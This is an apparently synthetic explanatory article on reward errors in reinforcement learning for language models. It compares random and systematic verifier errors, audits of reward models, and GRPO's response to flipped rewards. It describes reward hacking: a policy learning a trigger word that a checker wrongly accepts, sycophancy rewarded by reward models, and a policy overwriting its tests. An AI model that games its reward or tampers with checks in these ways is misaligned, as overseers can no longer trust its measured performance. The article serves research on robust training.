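# Synthetic reward corruption and naturally occurring reward model errors as tests of robustness

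## Reward errors and the two ways of testing against them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its outputs a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. For large language models, the reward usually comes from either a second model that imitates human preferences or a program that checks answers. Both make mistakes, and training then makes the outputs they wrongly score highly more likely.

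Researchers have proposed many methods meant to work despite faulty rewards, and they test these methods in two ways. In a synthetic test, they corrupt a reward they trust, most often by flipping a fixed share of its verdicts at random. In a natural test, they train on a reward that already has errors. A method that works under synthetic corruption may not work under the errors of a real reward, yet many claims of robustness depend on the assumption that it will.

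### How a reward trains a policy

The model in training is the policy. Formally it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y for each prompt x: given the same maths question twice, it may produce two different answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the usual training objective as an average reward minus a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

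E is the average over prompts and over outputs sampled from the policy. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, normally the model before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Some recent training runs for reasoning models drop the penalty. Each output receives a single reward as a whole. The formula reflects what the designer wanted only through r.

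Where quality is a matter of preference, r comes from a reward model. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the chosen answer higher. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

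Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model of this kind therefore has no built-in score that separates right answers from wrong ones. It makes an error when it scores a worse answer above a better one.

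When an answer is clearly right or wrong, the reward can come instead from a verifier, which is any program or model that marks an output right or wrong. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box. A short program then extracts the boxed number, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

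Some verifiers are more complex. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of verifier errors, *Checking the Checkers*, distinguishes answer checkers like the one above from two other types. Execution-based checkers run the output, for example by testing a program against its unit tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference.

A reward becomes a training signal only by comparison. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, the policy answers the same prompt several times and each answer competes with the rest of its group:

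advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the answer receives this advantage. A positive value makes the answer more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

Suppose the policy answers the primes question four times, with 77, 58 (it omitted 19), 78 (it counted 1 as a prime) and 75 (it omitted 2). A correct checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker wrongly accepts 78, the rewards become 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the advantages +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training now encourages 78 instead of discouraging it, and encourages 77 less strongly. If the checker instead wrongly rejects 77, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

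GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which magnifies isolated errors. When a prompt is too hard for the policy and every answer is wrong, a single mistakenly accepted answer gets the largest advantage the formula can give, which is 1.73 in a group of four and 2.65 in a group of eight. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

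### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two rewards need separate names. The intended reward is the one the designer wants an output to get, and the observed reward is the one the training process actually pays. To compare them, an experimenter needs an oracle, a trusted scorer that stands in for the intended reward. When both rewards are 0 or 1, two rates summarise the mismatch:

false positive rate = P(observed = 1 | intended = 0)

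false negative rate = P(observed = 0 | intended = 1)

A false positive is a wrong output that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct output that does not. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model reward noise using only the rates of these two errors, which can vary over time. Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, combines the two error rates into one number. The rates do not specify which outputs the errors affect.

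One broken version of the primes checker gives each wrong answer a reward of 1 with probability 20%. Another is accurate except that it accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly". *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) plants this trigger in an arithmetic checker. Under its definitions, the first version's errors are random and the second's are systematic. An error is random if, once the intended reward is fixed, it does not depend on the prompt or the output. It is systematic if it depends on some property of either, so that it recurs whenever the property does.

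If 5 in 100 wrong answers contain "Certainly" when training starts, the phrase checker has a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 20% for the coin-tosser. Anyone choosing by error rate would choose the phrase checker.

Under the coin-tosser, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.2 however the policy words it. Wrong answers are rewarded at random, so over many groups the misplaced advantages favour no particular way of writing. Under the phrase checker, a wrong answer gets 1 if it contains the word and 0 otherwise. Whenever the word appears in a group of otherwise rejected answers, training makes it more likely to appear again. The false positive rate can therefore climb from 5% towards 100% even though the checker hasn't changed. Once every answer contains the word, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. Egashira and colleagues also distinguish random noise, whose rates stay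 constant throughout training, from systematic errors, whose rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker. If the magic word were a string of symbols that the policy never writes, the flaw would have no effect on training, though a change of model or prompt might make the string appear. Running the checker over a fixed set of old answers can reveal such a flaw, but not whether the policy will produce the trigger in a given training run.

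Many systematic errors are not exploitable. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". This systematic false negative loses some training signal but does not reward a wrong answer, and the policy can learn to avoid it by writing fractions. Other errors depend on the prompt, which the policy does not choose.

The same division applies to preference data, although Bradley–Terry already treats human choices as a noisy reflection of underlying quality. Suppose the better of two answers wins 90% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If one label in five is flipped at random, it wins 74% and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.0, but the better answer still scores higher. If annotators instead lean towards longer answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and a policy can always write more. Lambert's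 example is verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful.

When the policy does find such a route, it gains observed reward while the intended reward stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They showed that, across all stochastic policies, this can hold for two non-equivalent reward functions only if one of them is constant. Nearly every imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle, so the practical question is whether training produces a policy that hacks it.

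Where to set the bar is a matter of choice. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward drops below that of the base policy, the one it is compared against. Imagine a base policy that gets half its sums right and, after training on the phrase checker, still gets half of them right but opens every answer with "Certainly". Its observed reward has risen to 100%. On the broad definition it has hacked the reward, and on the narrower one it has not, since nothing got worse. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a method "prevents reward hacking" while looking at the same curves. (Over-optimisation, the common name for a proxy score that keeps rising after true quality has peaked, describes a closely related pattern.)

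### Three faults that share the name of noise

Researchers use "noisy reward" to mean at least three different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) distinguish two of them by noting that a verifiable reward needs both a correct reference answer and a reliable way to compare the model's answer with it.

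If the answer key for the primes question has 58 instead of 77, the label is wrong. Even a flawless checker will reject every 77 and reward every 58, producing false negatives and false positives on the same prompt, until someone corrects the key. If the key has 77 but the program fails to extract the number from an unusual layout, or accepts anything containing "Certainly", the checker is faulty and the fix is better code or a better judge.

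A third possibility is that the key and checker both work but the reward measures the wrong thing. For example, the designer may want sound reasoning, but the policy makes two errors that cancel out and reaches 77 by luck. Comparing final answers more accurately will not catch this. A similar limit applies to rubrics, the lists of criteria that a model-based judge scores one by one. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge gives fewer wrong verdicts but does not fix badly chosen criteria.

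How an outcome is classified depends on how the intended reward is defined. The lucky 77 is a true positive from a reward that requires too little if "right" means a correct final answer, but a false positive if "right" means valid reasoning throughout. Reporting an error rate requires choosing a definition, which papers sometimes leave unstated. A policy with enough access may also alter the verifier or its environment, for instance by overwriting the tests. This fault fits none of the three names well, and Gupta and Joshi list it as a separate point of entry.

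Zhu and Kang regard verifier errors as engineering issues that can often be fixed, and wrong annotations as the persistent bottleneck. That seems fair for a program that compares numbers, but it is less convincing for model-based verifiers, whose errors don't come from a faulty line of code. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists positional bias and sensitivity to prompt phrasing among the documented failures of model-based verifiers, and concludes that their noise is neither uniform nor independent.

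### A known truth or realistic errors

In a synthetic test, the experimenter knows the correct reward. Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can check exactly, and then added errors to the rewards. This let them track the intended reward, the observed reward and both error rates throughout training. For this reason, they used only tasks where running a true verifier was practical. They acknowledge a limitation of this approach, which is that real verifiers may have several failure modes that interact and that depend on the input as well as the output.

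A natural test, unlike a synthetic one, uses the errors that a real checker, test suite or group of annotators makes, in their real proportions and with their real correlations. But the experimenter usually has no clean truth to measure against, because a perfect reward was too expensive or did not exist. A stronger model, a larger set of tests or a human audit can serve as the oracle, though each has errors of its own. If the observed reward and the oracle's score both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found outputs that both score too highly.

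Whether a reward error is synthetic or natural depends on where it came from, which is separate from whether it is random or systematic. The "Certainly" trigger is both synthetic and systematic, as are the wrong labels that Zhu and Kang took from a model's own outputs. Those labels resemble real mistakes far more closely than random answers do. Because synthetic tests can vary in how closely they match real conditions, readers should check which errors a test contained before considering how many there were.

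Anyone choosing a training method needs to know whether success on one kind of test predicts success on the other. Suppose a method estimates a checker's error rate and subtracts the average effect of those errors. It should do well on the coin-tosser, whose 20% rate stays constant and applies equally to every wrong answer. On the phrase checker, its initial estimate of 5% would soon be out of date, and it would subtract the same amount from wrong answers with and without the word, so the word would keep its advantage. The method's success against random flips would therefore not show how well it handles the phrase. Finding out whether actual methods fail in this way takes experiments that run the same methods under both kinds of error and compare how they rank. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the remedies in their survey had been tested against only one kind.

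## Measuring the errors a real reward makes

Using a synthetic test in place of a real reward requires knowing what errors the real reward makes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts, because the log records a reward of 1 for both a right answer and an accepted wrong one. An audit must therefore compare each output's reward with an oracle's verdict.

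### Which way the errors run

Rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three widely used maths verifiers on answers from an open reasoning model and treated GPT-4o's judgments as ground truth. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the more challenging datasets. On general science questions, one verifier accepted just 47% of the correct answers.

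The 99% is the share of accepted answers that are right, so the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, can be much higher than 1%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and a checker accepts 774 of the right ones. If 99% of what it accepts is right, it has also accepted about 8 of the 100 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 8%. Similarly, in an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers turned out to be right. That is not the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that are rejected, because it also depends on how often the policy was right.

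Model-based verifiers mostly err in the other direction. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a verifier as a noisy channel with a separate rate for each type of error. The first two rows below give the rates they measured on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, as Gupta and Joshi report them. The third row comes from another study in the survey. That study tested a maths reward model on a set of answers, some of them artificially corrupted.

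| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM is a learned model that errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, so a verifier's type does not determine the direction of its errors. Its J is fairly close to the judge's, so comparing the two by J alone would not show that only the judge often rewards wrong answers.

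Some programs are exceptions too. Unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect code, since a test suite covers only some of the ways a program can fail. But when a language model wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. A rule-based checker can also accept many wrong answers if it tests a proxy for the real goal. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that checks only the predicted labels, so a policy can pass by listing labels without finding the rule behind them. They conclude that whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what it tests and who built it.

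A checker's errors also depend on its configuration. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits checkers without a separate oracle by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection is a false negative. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two of them used the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, which better clean-up code could largely fix. Real policies do not produce such rewrites in these proportions, so the percentages are not error rates for any training run.

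Xin also separated rejections from missing verdicts. One configuration crashed, timed out or failed to parse the answer on 12.7% of the rewrites and correctly accepted all the others. A training loop that assigns a reward of 0 to these failures would still turn them into false negatives, but they need a different fix from incorrect rejections.

### Errors that depend on features of the output

The configuration that often failed to return a verdict was also too lenient with large numbers, because it accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. When Xin gave it answers that were off by one, it rejected every one it judged if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one if the reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate for these answers, 16.0%, therefore doesn't describe its behaviour on either small or large numbers.

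Reward model scores have no threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones, so auditors usually compare pairs of answers. They change some feature of the prompt or the answers and check how often the better answer still scores higher, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes to pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The changes include paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code, and are meant to preserve the meaning, or at least which response ranks higher. One change exposed a flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs, where the better response always puts its final answer in a box and the worse one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two layouts reduced accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score had evidently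 come from the layout.

Under some of the other changes, accuracy fell below 50%, so the reward model preferred the worse answer more often than not. Of seven classifier reward models, the one that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes, so a ranking on clean data may not hold on messier input.

A reward model's accuracy falls only when its ranking of two answers flips from right to wrong. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead measure confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins. If a typing error cuts the better answer's lead from 2 points to 0.4, confidence falls from 88% to 60% while accuracy stays the same. They apply ten kinds of realistic disturbance and record the change in confidence for each pair. To test whether an average drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of these changes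 many times and count how often the resulting average is at least as extreme. They judge a reward model unsuitable for a scenario only if the drop is statistically significant and large relative to the spread of the changes.

A fixed list of changes can only find the weaknesses its author thought of. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide the search for weaknesses. As a language model trained to give good answers writes a response, REFORM steers it towards low reward, which yields good answers that score badly. It also steers a model trained on reversed preferences towards high reward, which yields bad answers that score well. Random edits and hand-picked attributes also found overrated bad answers but largely failed to find underrated good ones, so an audit that relies on them could get the direction of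 the errors wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang also padded, capitalised, repeated and misspelled parts of the test responses, which made ordinary reward models rank fewer pairs correctly.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) varies the substance of an answer, whereas these three audits mostly vary its form. Its RewardHackBench has 1,203 pairs in which the worse answer resembles the better one in form but has a specific fault, such as invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a reply to a slightly different question. Lawyers helped write the legal and compliance pairs, where the two answers have almost the same average length. Eight reward models ranked the better answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the pairs.

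The averages hide much larger failures on particular kinds of fault. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 74.2% overall and got every pair right for one of the 13 kinds. It got only 21.4% right when the fault was that the answer had lost caveats it needed. A policy trained on that reward would often score higher by sounding more certain than it should.

### Length, style and agreement

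Length is hard to audit because longer answers often do contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content, and that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. The raw correlation therefore overstates the error. Pairs of equal length avoid this problem, which is why Liu and colleagues controlled for length in their legal pairs. They tested style by pairing sound answers with polished ones that contained a mistake, and the eight reward models scored the sound answer higher in 71.5% to 88.1% of these pairs.

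Sycophancy is a bias towards agreeing with the user. An auditor can test for it by adding a wrong opinion to the prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five reward models switched to the user's wrong answer on between 11.7% and 86.9% of the questions they otherwise got right. The rate also varied widely between datasets for a single model. AllenAI-Llama-8B switched on 75.6% of questions in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but on 26.5% in PlausibleQA, another dataset. An auditor who used only PlausibleQA would have underestimated the problem.

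Training depends on average rewards over many samples, which a single pair of answers may not represent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore scores 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contains a misconception. For a significant portion of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

Such a bias can enter through the preference labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled preferences under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Randomly flipping a minority of labels would not normally have this effect, because it weakens preferences without reversing them.

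The biases are also linked to each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 experiment in which training a policy to exploit only length or only sycophancy also increased the other. An audit that varies one feature at a time can miss such links.

### Correlated errors

Two verifiers with the same error rate can differ in whether their errors fall on the same items. Suppose n verdicts are equally variable and each pair of them has correlation r. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. This gives an effective number of independent verdicts, a measure that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling:

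effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, the effective number is n. If r is 1, the effective number is 1, because every later verdict repeats the first. For any r above 0, the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows.

In GRPO, the n verdicts can be those on a single group of answers. For *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 maths prompts from a small Qwen model, scored them with rule-based checkers and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group:

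8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 8 / 4.71 ≈ 1.7

Even a group of 64 would contain only about 1.9 independent verdicts at this correlation.

One possible reason is that answers to the same prompt tend to take the same form. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. It was only 0.09 for trailing whitespace, although whitespace and punctuation were the most common causes of failure in Xin's audit of rewritten answers. So the most common errors are not necessarily the ones that affect a whole group at once and leave GRPO nothing to learn from.

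Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If half the prompts were easy and half hard, a checker that erred on 10% of answers to easy prompts and 90% of answers to hard ones would show a correlation of 0.64 across the dataset, even with independent errors within each prompt. Xin acknowledges this but does not separate shared difficulty from dependence between the errors themselves. The errors were also identified by comparing rule-based verdicts with the answer key, without human labels, so the estimate may mix the checker's mistakes with the policy's. The 0.53 correlation is better read as a sign that errors cluster by prompt than as a measure of how far one checker error causes or predicts another.

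The evidence on judges is stronger. A panel of judges should outvote individual mistakes if the judges err on different items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones.

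The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, so a unanimous verdict from such a panel is weaker evidence than one from independent judges. Kohli did control for difficulty here, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, and it explained only 6.8% of the gap. The result was similar on RewardBench, where the panel had 2.0 effective votes.

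### Error rates that move with the policy

Most audits use a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Youden's J cannot exceed the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers rejected, so it was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's answers.

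Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on the same problems, so harder questions do not explain the fall. Their case studies suggest that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier for a judge to detect, while strong models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. Difficulty affected the other kind of error. Judges recognised fewer right answers to hard problems, partly because they solved the problems themselves for comparison and got them wrong.

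Rule-based checkers also do worse on stronger models, but here the error is the opposite one, rejecting right answers. Huang and colleagues found that one checker accepted 92% of the right answers from two long-reasoning models, a lower share than for weaker models. They attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve, and whose answers the rules misjudge.

Both comparisons are between different models, not stages of one training run, so they are indirect evidence that error rates drift during training. Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training.

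Even then, the policy's outputs at the start of training may not include the ones that matter later. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on answers that contained no valid solution and were written to win acceptance. One generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, accepted 77.9% of one kind of these answers. Two discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds tested. An audit of a weak policy's ordinary outputs might not show this difference. A separate question is whether a static audit can forecast the course of training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports one that did.

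### What a constant flip rate leaves out

An experimenter who knows only that Xin's checker with the 0.01% tolerance accepts 16% of off-by-one answers could match that rate with a program that accepts each such answer with probability 16%. If all eight answers in a group are off by one, the program accepts all of them in about one of every 2.3 million such groups. The real checker accepts all of them whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, and none of them otherwise. The policy can still learn to prefer the right answer when trained with the program, because that answer earns more reward on average. But when the reference is 10,000, the real checker always gives 10,001 the same reward, so no amount of training on that reward will teach the policy to prefer 10,000.

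An experimenter can build some of the structure of real errors into synthetic corruption. The false positive and false negative rates are easy to set separately. A symmetric flip, which uses the same rate for both, poorly imitates the rule-based checker on MATH-500, which accepted no wrong answers. Flipping all the verdicts on a prompt together reproduces some of the correlation between errors, and a rule such as "accept if the number is large" ties the errors to a feature of the answer. Drift is harder to imitate because the later error rates depend on what the policy learns to write. A test with a constant flip rate omits drift, so it cannot show whether a method would stop the policy from raising the false positive rate.

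## Testing with random and sign-flipped rewards

Random flips are the simplest form of synthetic corruption. They take little effort, require no knowledge of how real checkers fail, and let the experimenter set the error rate exactly. Some policies learn almost as well when the verdicts on 40% of questions are reversed as when none are. How strongly this suggests robustness depends on how the experimenter draws the errors and how much the policy would have improved without a correct reward.

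### Building the corruption

The test is older than its use on language models. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, wanted to train game-playing and control agents on unreliable rewards, such as those from a robot's sensors. They described the errors with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each observed reward for each intended one. For a verifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the matrix is:

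| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Intended 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The determinant of this matrix is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is also Youden's J. Wang and colleagues proved that if the matrix is known and the learner corrects for it, the learner needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as it would with clean rewards, or about 2.8 times as many here.

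The matrix rests on the strong assumption that all errors are random. But some assumption is unavoidable, because Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that corrupted rewards can mislead any agent if nothing limits the form of the corruption.

Rewards with more than two levels need a larger matrix. For a pendulum-balancing task with continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues cut the range into 17 intervals and treated each as a level. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix so that the observed rewards stay continuous and the corruption can change which policy is best.

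A sign flip replaces a reward r with −r. In CartPole, where an agent earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, Wang and colleagues flipped some of the +1s to −1s. When more than half are flipped, the average reward per step is negative, so the agent gets the most reward by letting the pole fall. At a noise rate of 0.7, four of the five algorithms trained without a correction for the noise scored below 20 out of 200.

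In GRPO, reversing the signs of a whole group's rewards has the same effect as swapping its 0s and 1s, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant. The two corruptions differ when applied to single answers, because a sign flip leaves a reward of 0 unchanged and so can penalise right answers without rewarding wrong ones.

Additive Gaussian noise is a gentler test than sign flips. It adds a random number with mean zero to each reward, so the average reward for any answer stays correct however large the noise is. Methods that cope with this noise can fail on flips. When Wang and colleagues tried a technique designed for zero-mean noise on their corrupted CartPole rewards, it generally did not lead to the best policy on its own. Results on one synthetic test may therefore not carry over even to another.

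### Flipping single answers, groups or questions

Two tests with the same flip rate can give GRPO very different signals. The table shows the advantages for the primes question when the four answers are 77, 58, 78 and 75, and for another group in which all four answers are wrong.

| Corruption | One right answer, then three wrong | Four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
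| Third answer flipped | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| Whole group flipped | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Noise of +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and 0 added | +1.62, −1.01, 0, −0.61 | +0.28, −1.39, +1.39, −0.28 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is exactly (1 − 2p) times its value with clean rewards. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are unaffected.

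Flipping the reward for one answer changes the ranking within its group. If the group's clean rewards are all equal, the flip also creates advantages where there would otherwise be none. Gaussian noise has the same effects, and in these groups GRPO's normalization scales even slight noise up to the size of ordinary advantages.

This difference grows as the policy improves and more groups contain only right answers. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right and each verdict has a 10% chance of flipping. About 81% of such groups will contain at least one flip, and a lone flipped answer gets an advantage of −3.87. These advantages average out to zero over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

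Group-level flips can also mislead comparisons of false positives with false negatives. Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of the two rates, making two random draws per group. One draw decided whether to reject all the correct answers in the group, and the other whether to accept all the incorrect ones. If only one of these happens, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from it. If both happen, all the rewards in the group are inverted. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of a formatting penalty, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse. Flipping the reward for each answer independently avoids this problem.

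In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the reward for every answer to a chosen question. They argue that flipping single answers barely counts as noise, because it only makes the reward sparser and slows convergence. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with a group average. Flipping the rewards for a question whose answers are all wrong can therefore encourage all of them under PPO, but would have no effect under GRPO.

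It also matters whether the experimenter randomly decides again whether to flip the reward each time a question reappears, as Plesner and colleagues did. Keeping the same questions flipped throughout training would introduce a systematic error, like a wrong answer key, with a J of −1 on every flipped question.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

If a verifier's errors are random, then for an answer with a given intended reward:

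average observed reward = false positive rate + J × intended reward

With the rates from the confusion matrix above, a right answer earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap between them is J, where a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant 0.1, and then divides by the standard deviation. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues derive the resulting gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers in a large group:

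normalised gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of all answers that earn the reward

If half the answers are wrong, q = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so σ ≈ 0.49 and the normalised gap is 0.6 / 0.49 ≈ 1.22. With clean rewards, q and σ are both 0.5 and the gap is 2.0. The training signal from the noisy verifier therefore still points in the right direction, but is about 61% as strong as with clean rewards.

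To see where this leads, Rad and colleagues follow p, the share of wrong answers to a prompt, over the course of training. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer:

rate of change of p = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) reflects how often the policy produces both kinds of answer. The other reflects how little a probability moves when it is already close to 0 or 1. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of learning:

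- If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0.
- If J is 0, training has no direction and the policy drifts.
- If J is below 0, the share of wrong answers rises towards 1.

As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy improves but not what it converges to. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

The argument requires that the policy sometimes produce a right answer, because nothing changes when every answer is wrong (p = 1), and that every wrong answer have the same chance of being accepted. The "Certainly" checker violates the second condition. Its J was 0.95 at the start of training, but it accepted wrong answers containing the word as often as right answers.

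### What the experiments found

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems with unit tests, GRPO with groups of eight, and no KL penalty. They flipped the verdict on each program independently and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

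| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction at the value of J that the model predicts. The near-total collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a verifier only slightly worse than chance. To explain this, Rad and colleagues suggest that as the policy gets worse, it may write longer responses that exceed the length limit. These automatically receive a reward of 0, which could lower the effective J further.

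The experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the endpoint. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell from two passes through the data where the curves would end up.

The two runs with J = 0.3 also show that J alone does not determine the speed, since the run with only false negatives did better than the run with only false positives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster convergence without false negatives, which is the opposite of what happened. The normalised gap early in training is a better explanation. At the start, 87% of answers were wrong on average, which gives a gap of about 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The gap is smaller with false positives because a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers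 rewards far more wrong answers than right ones at this stage.

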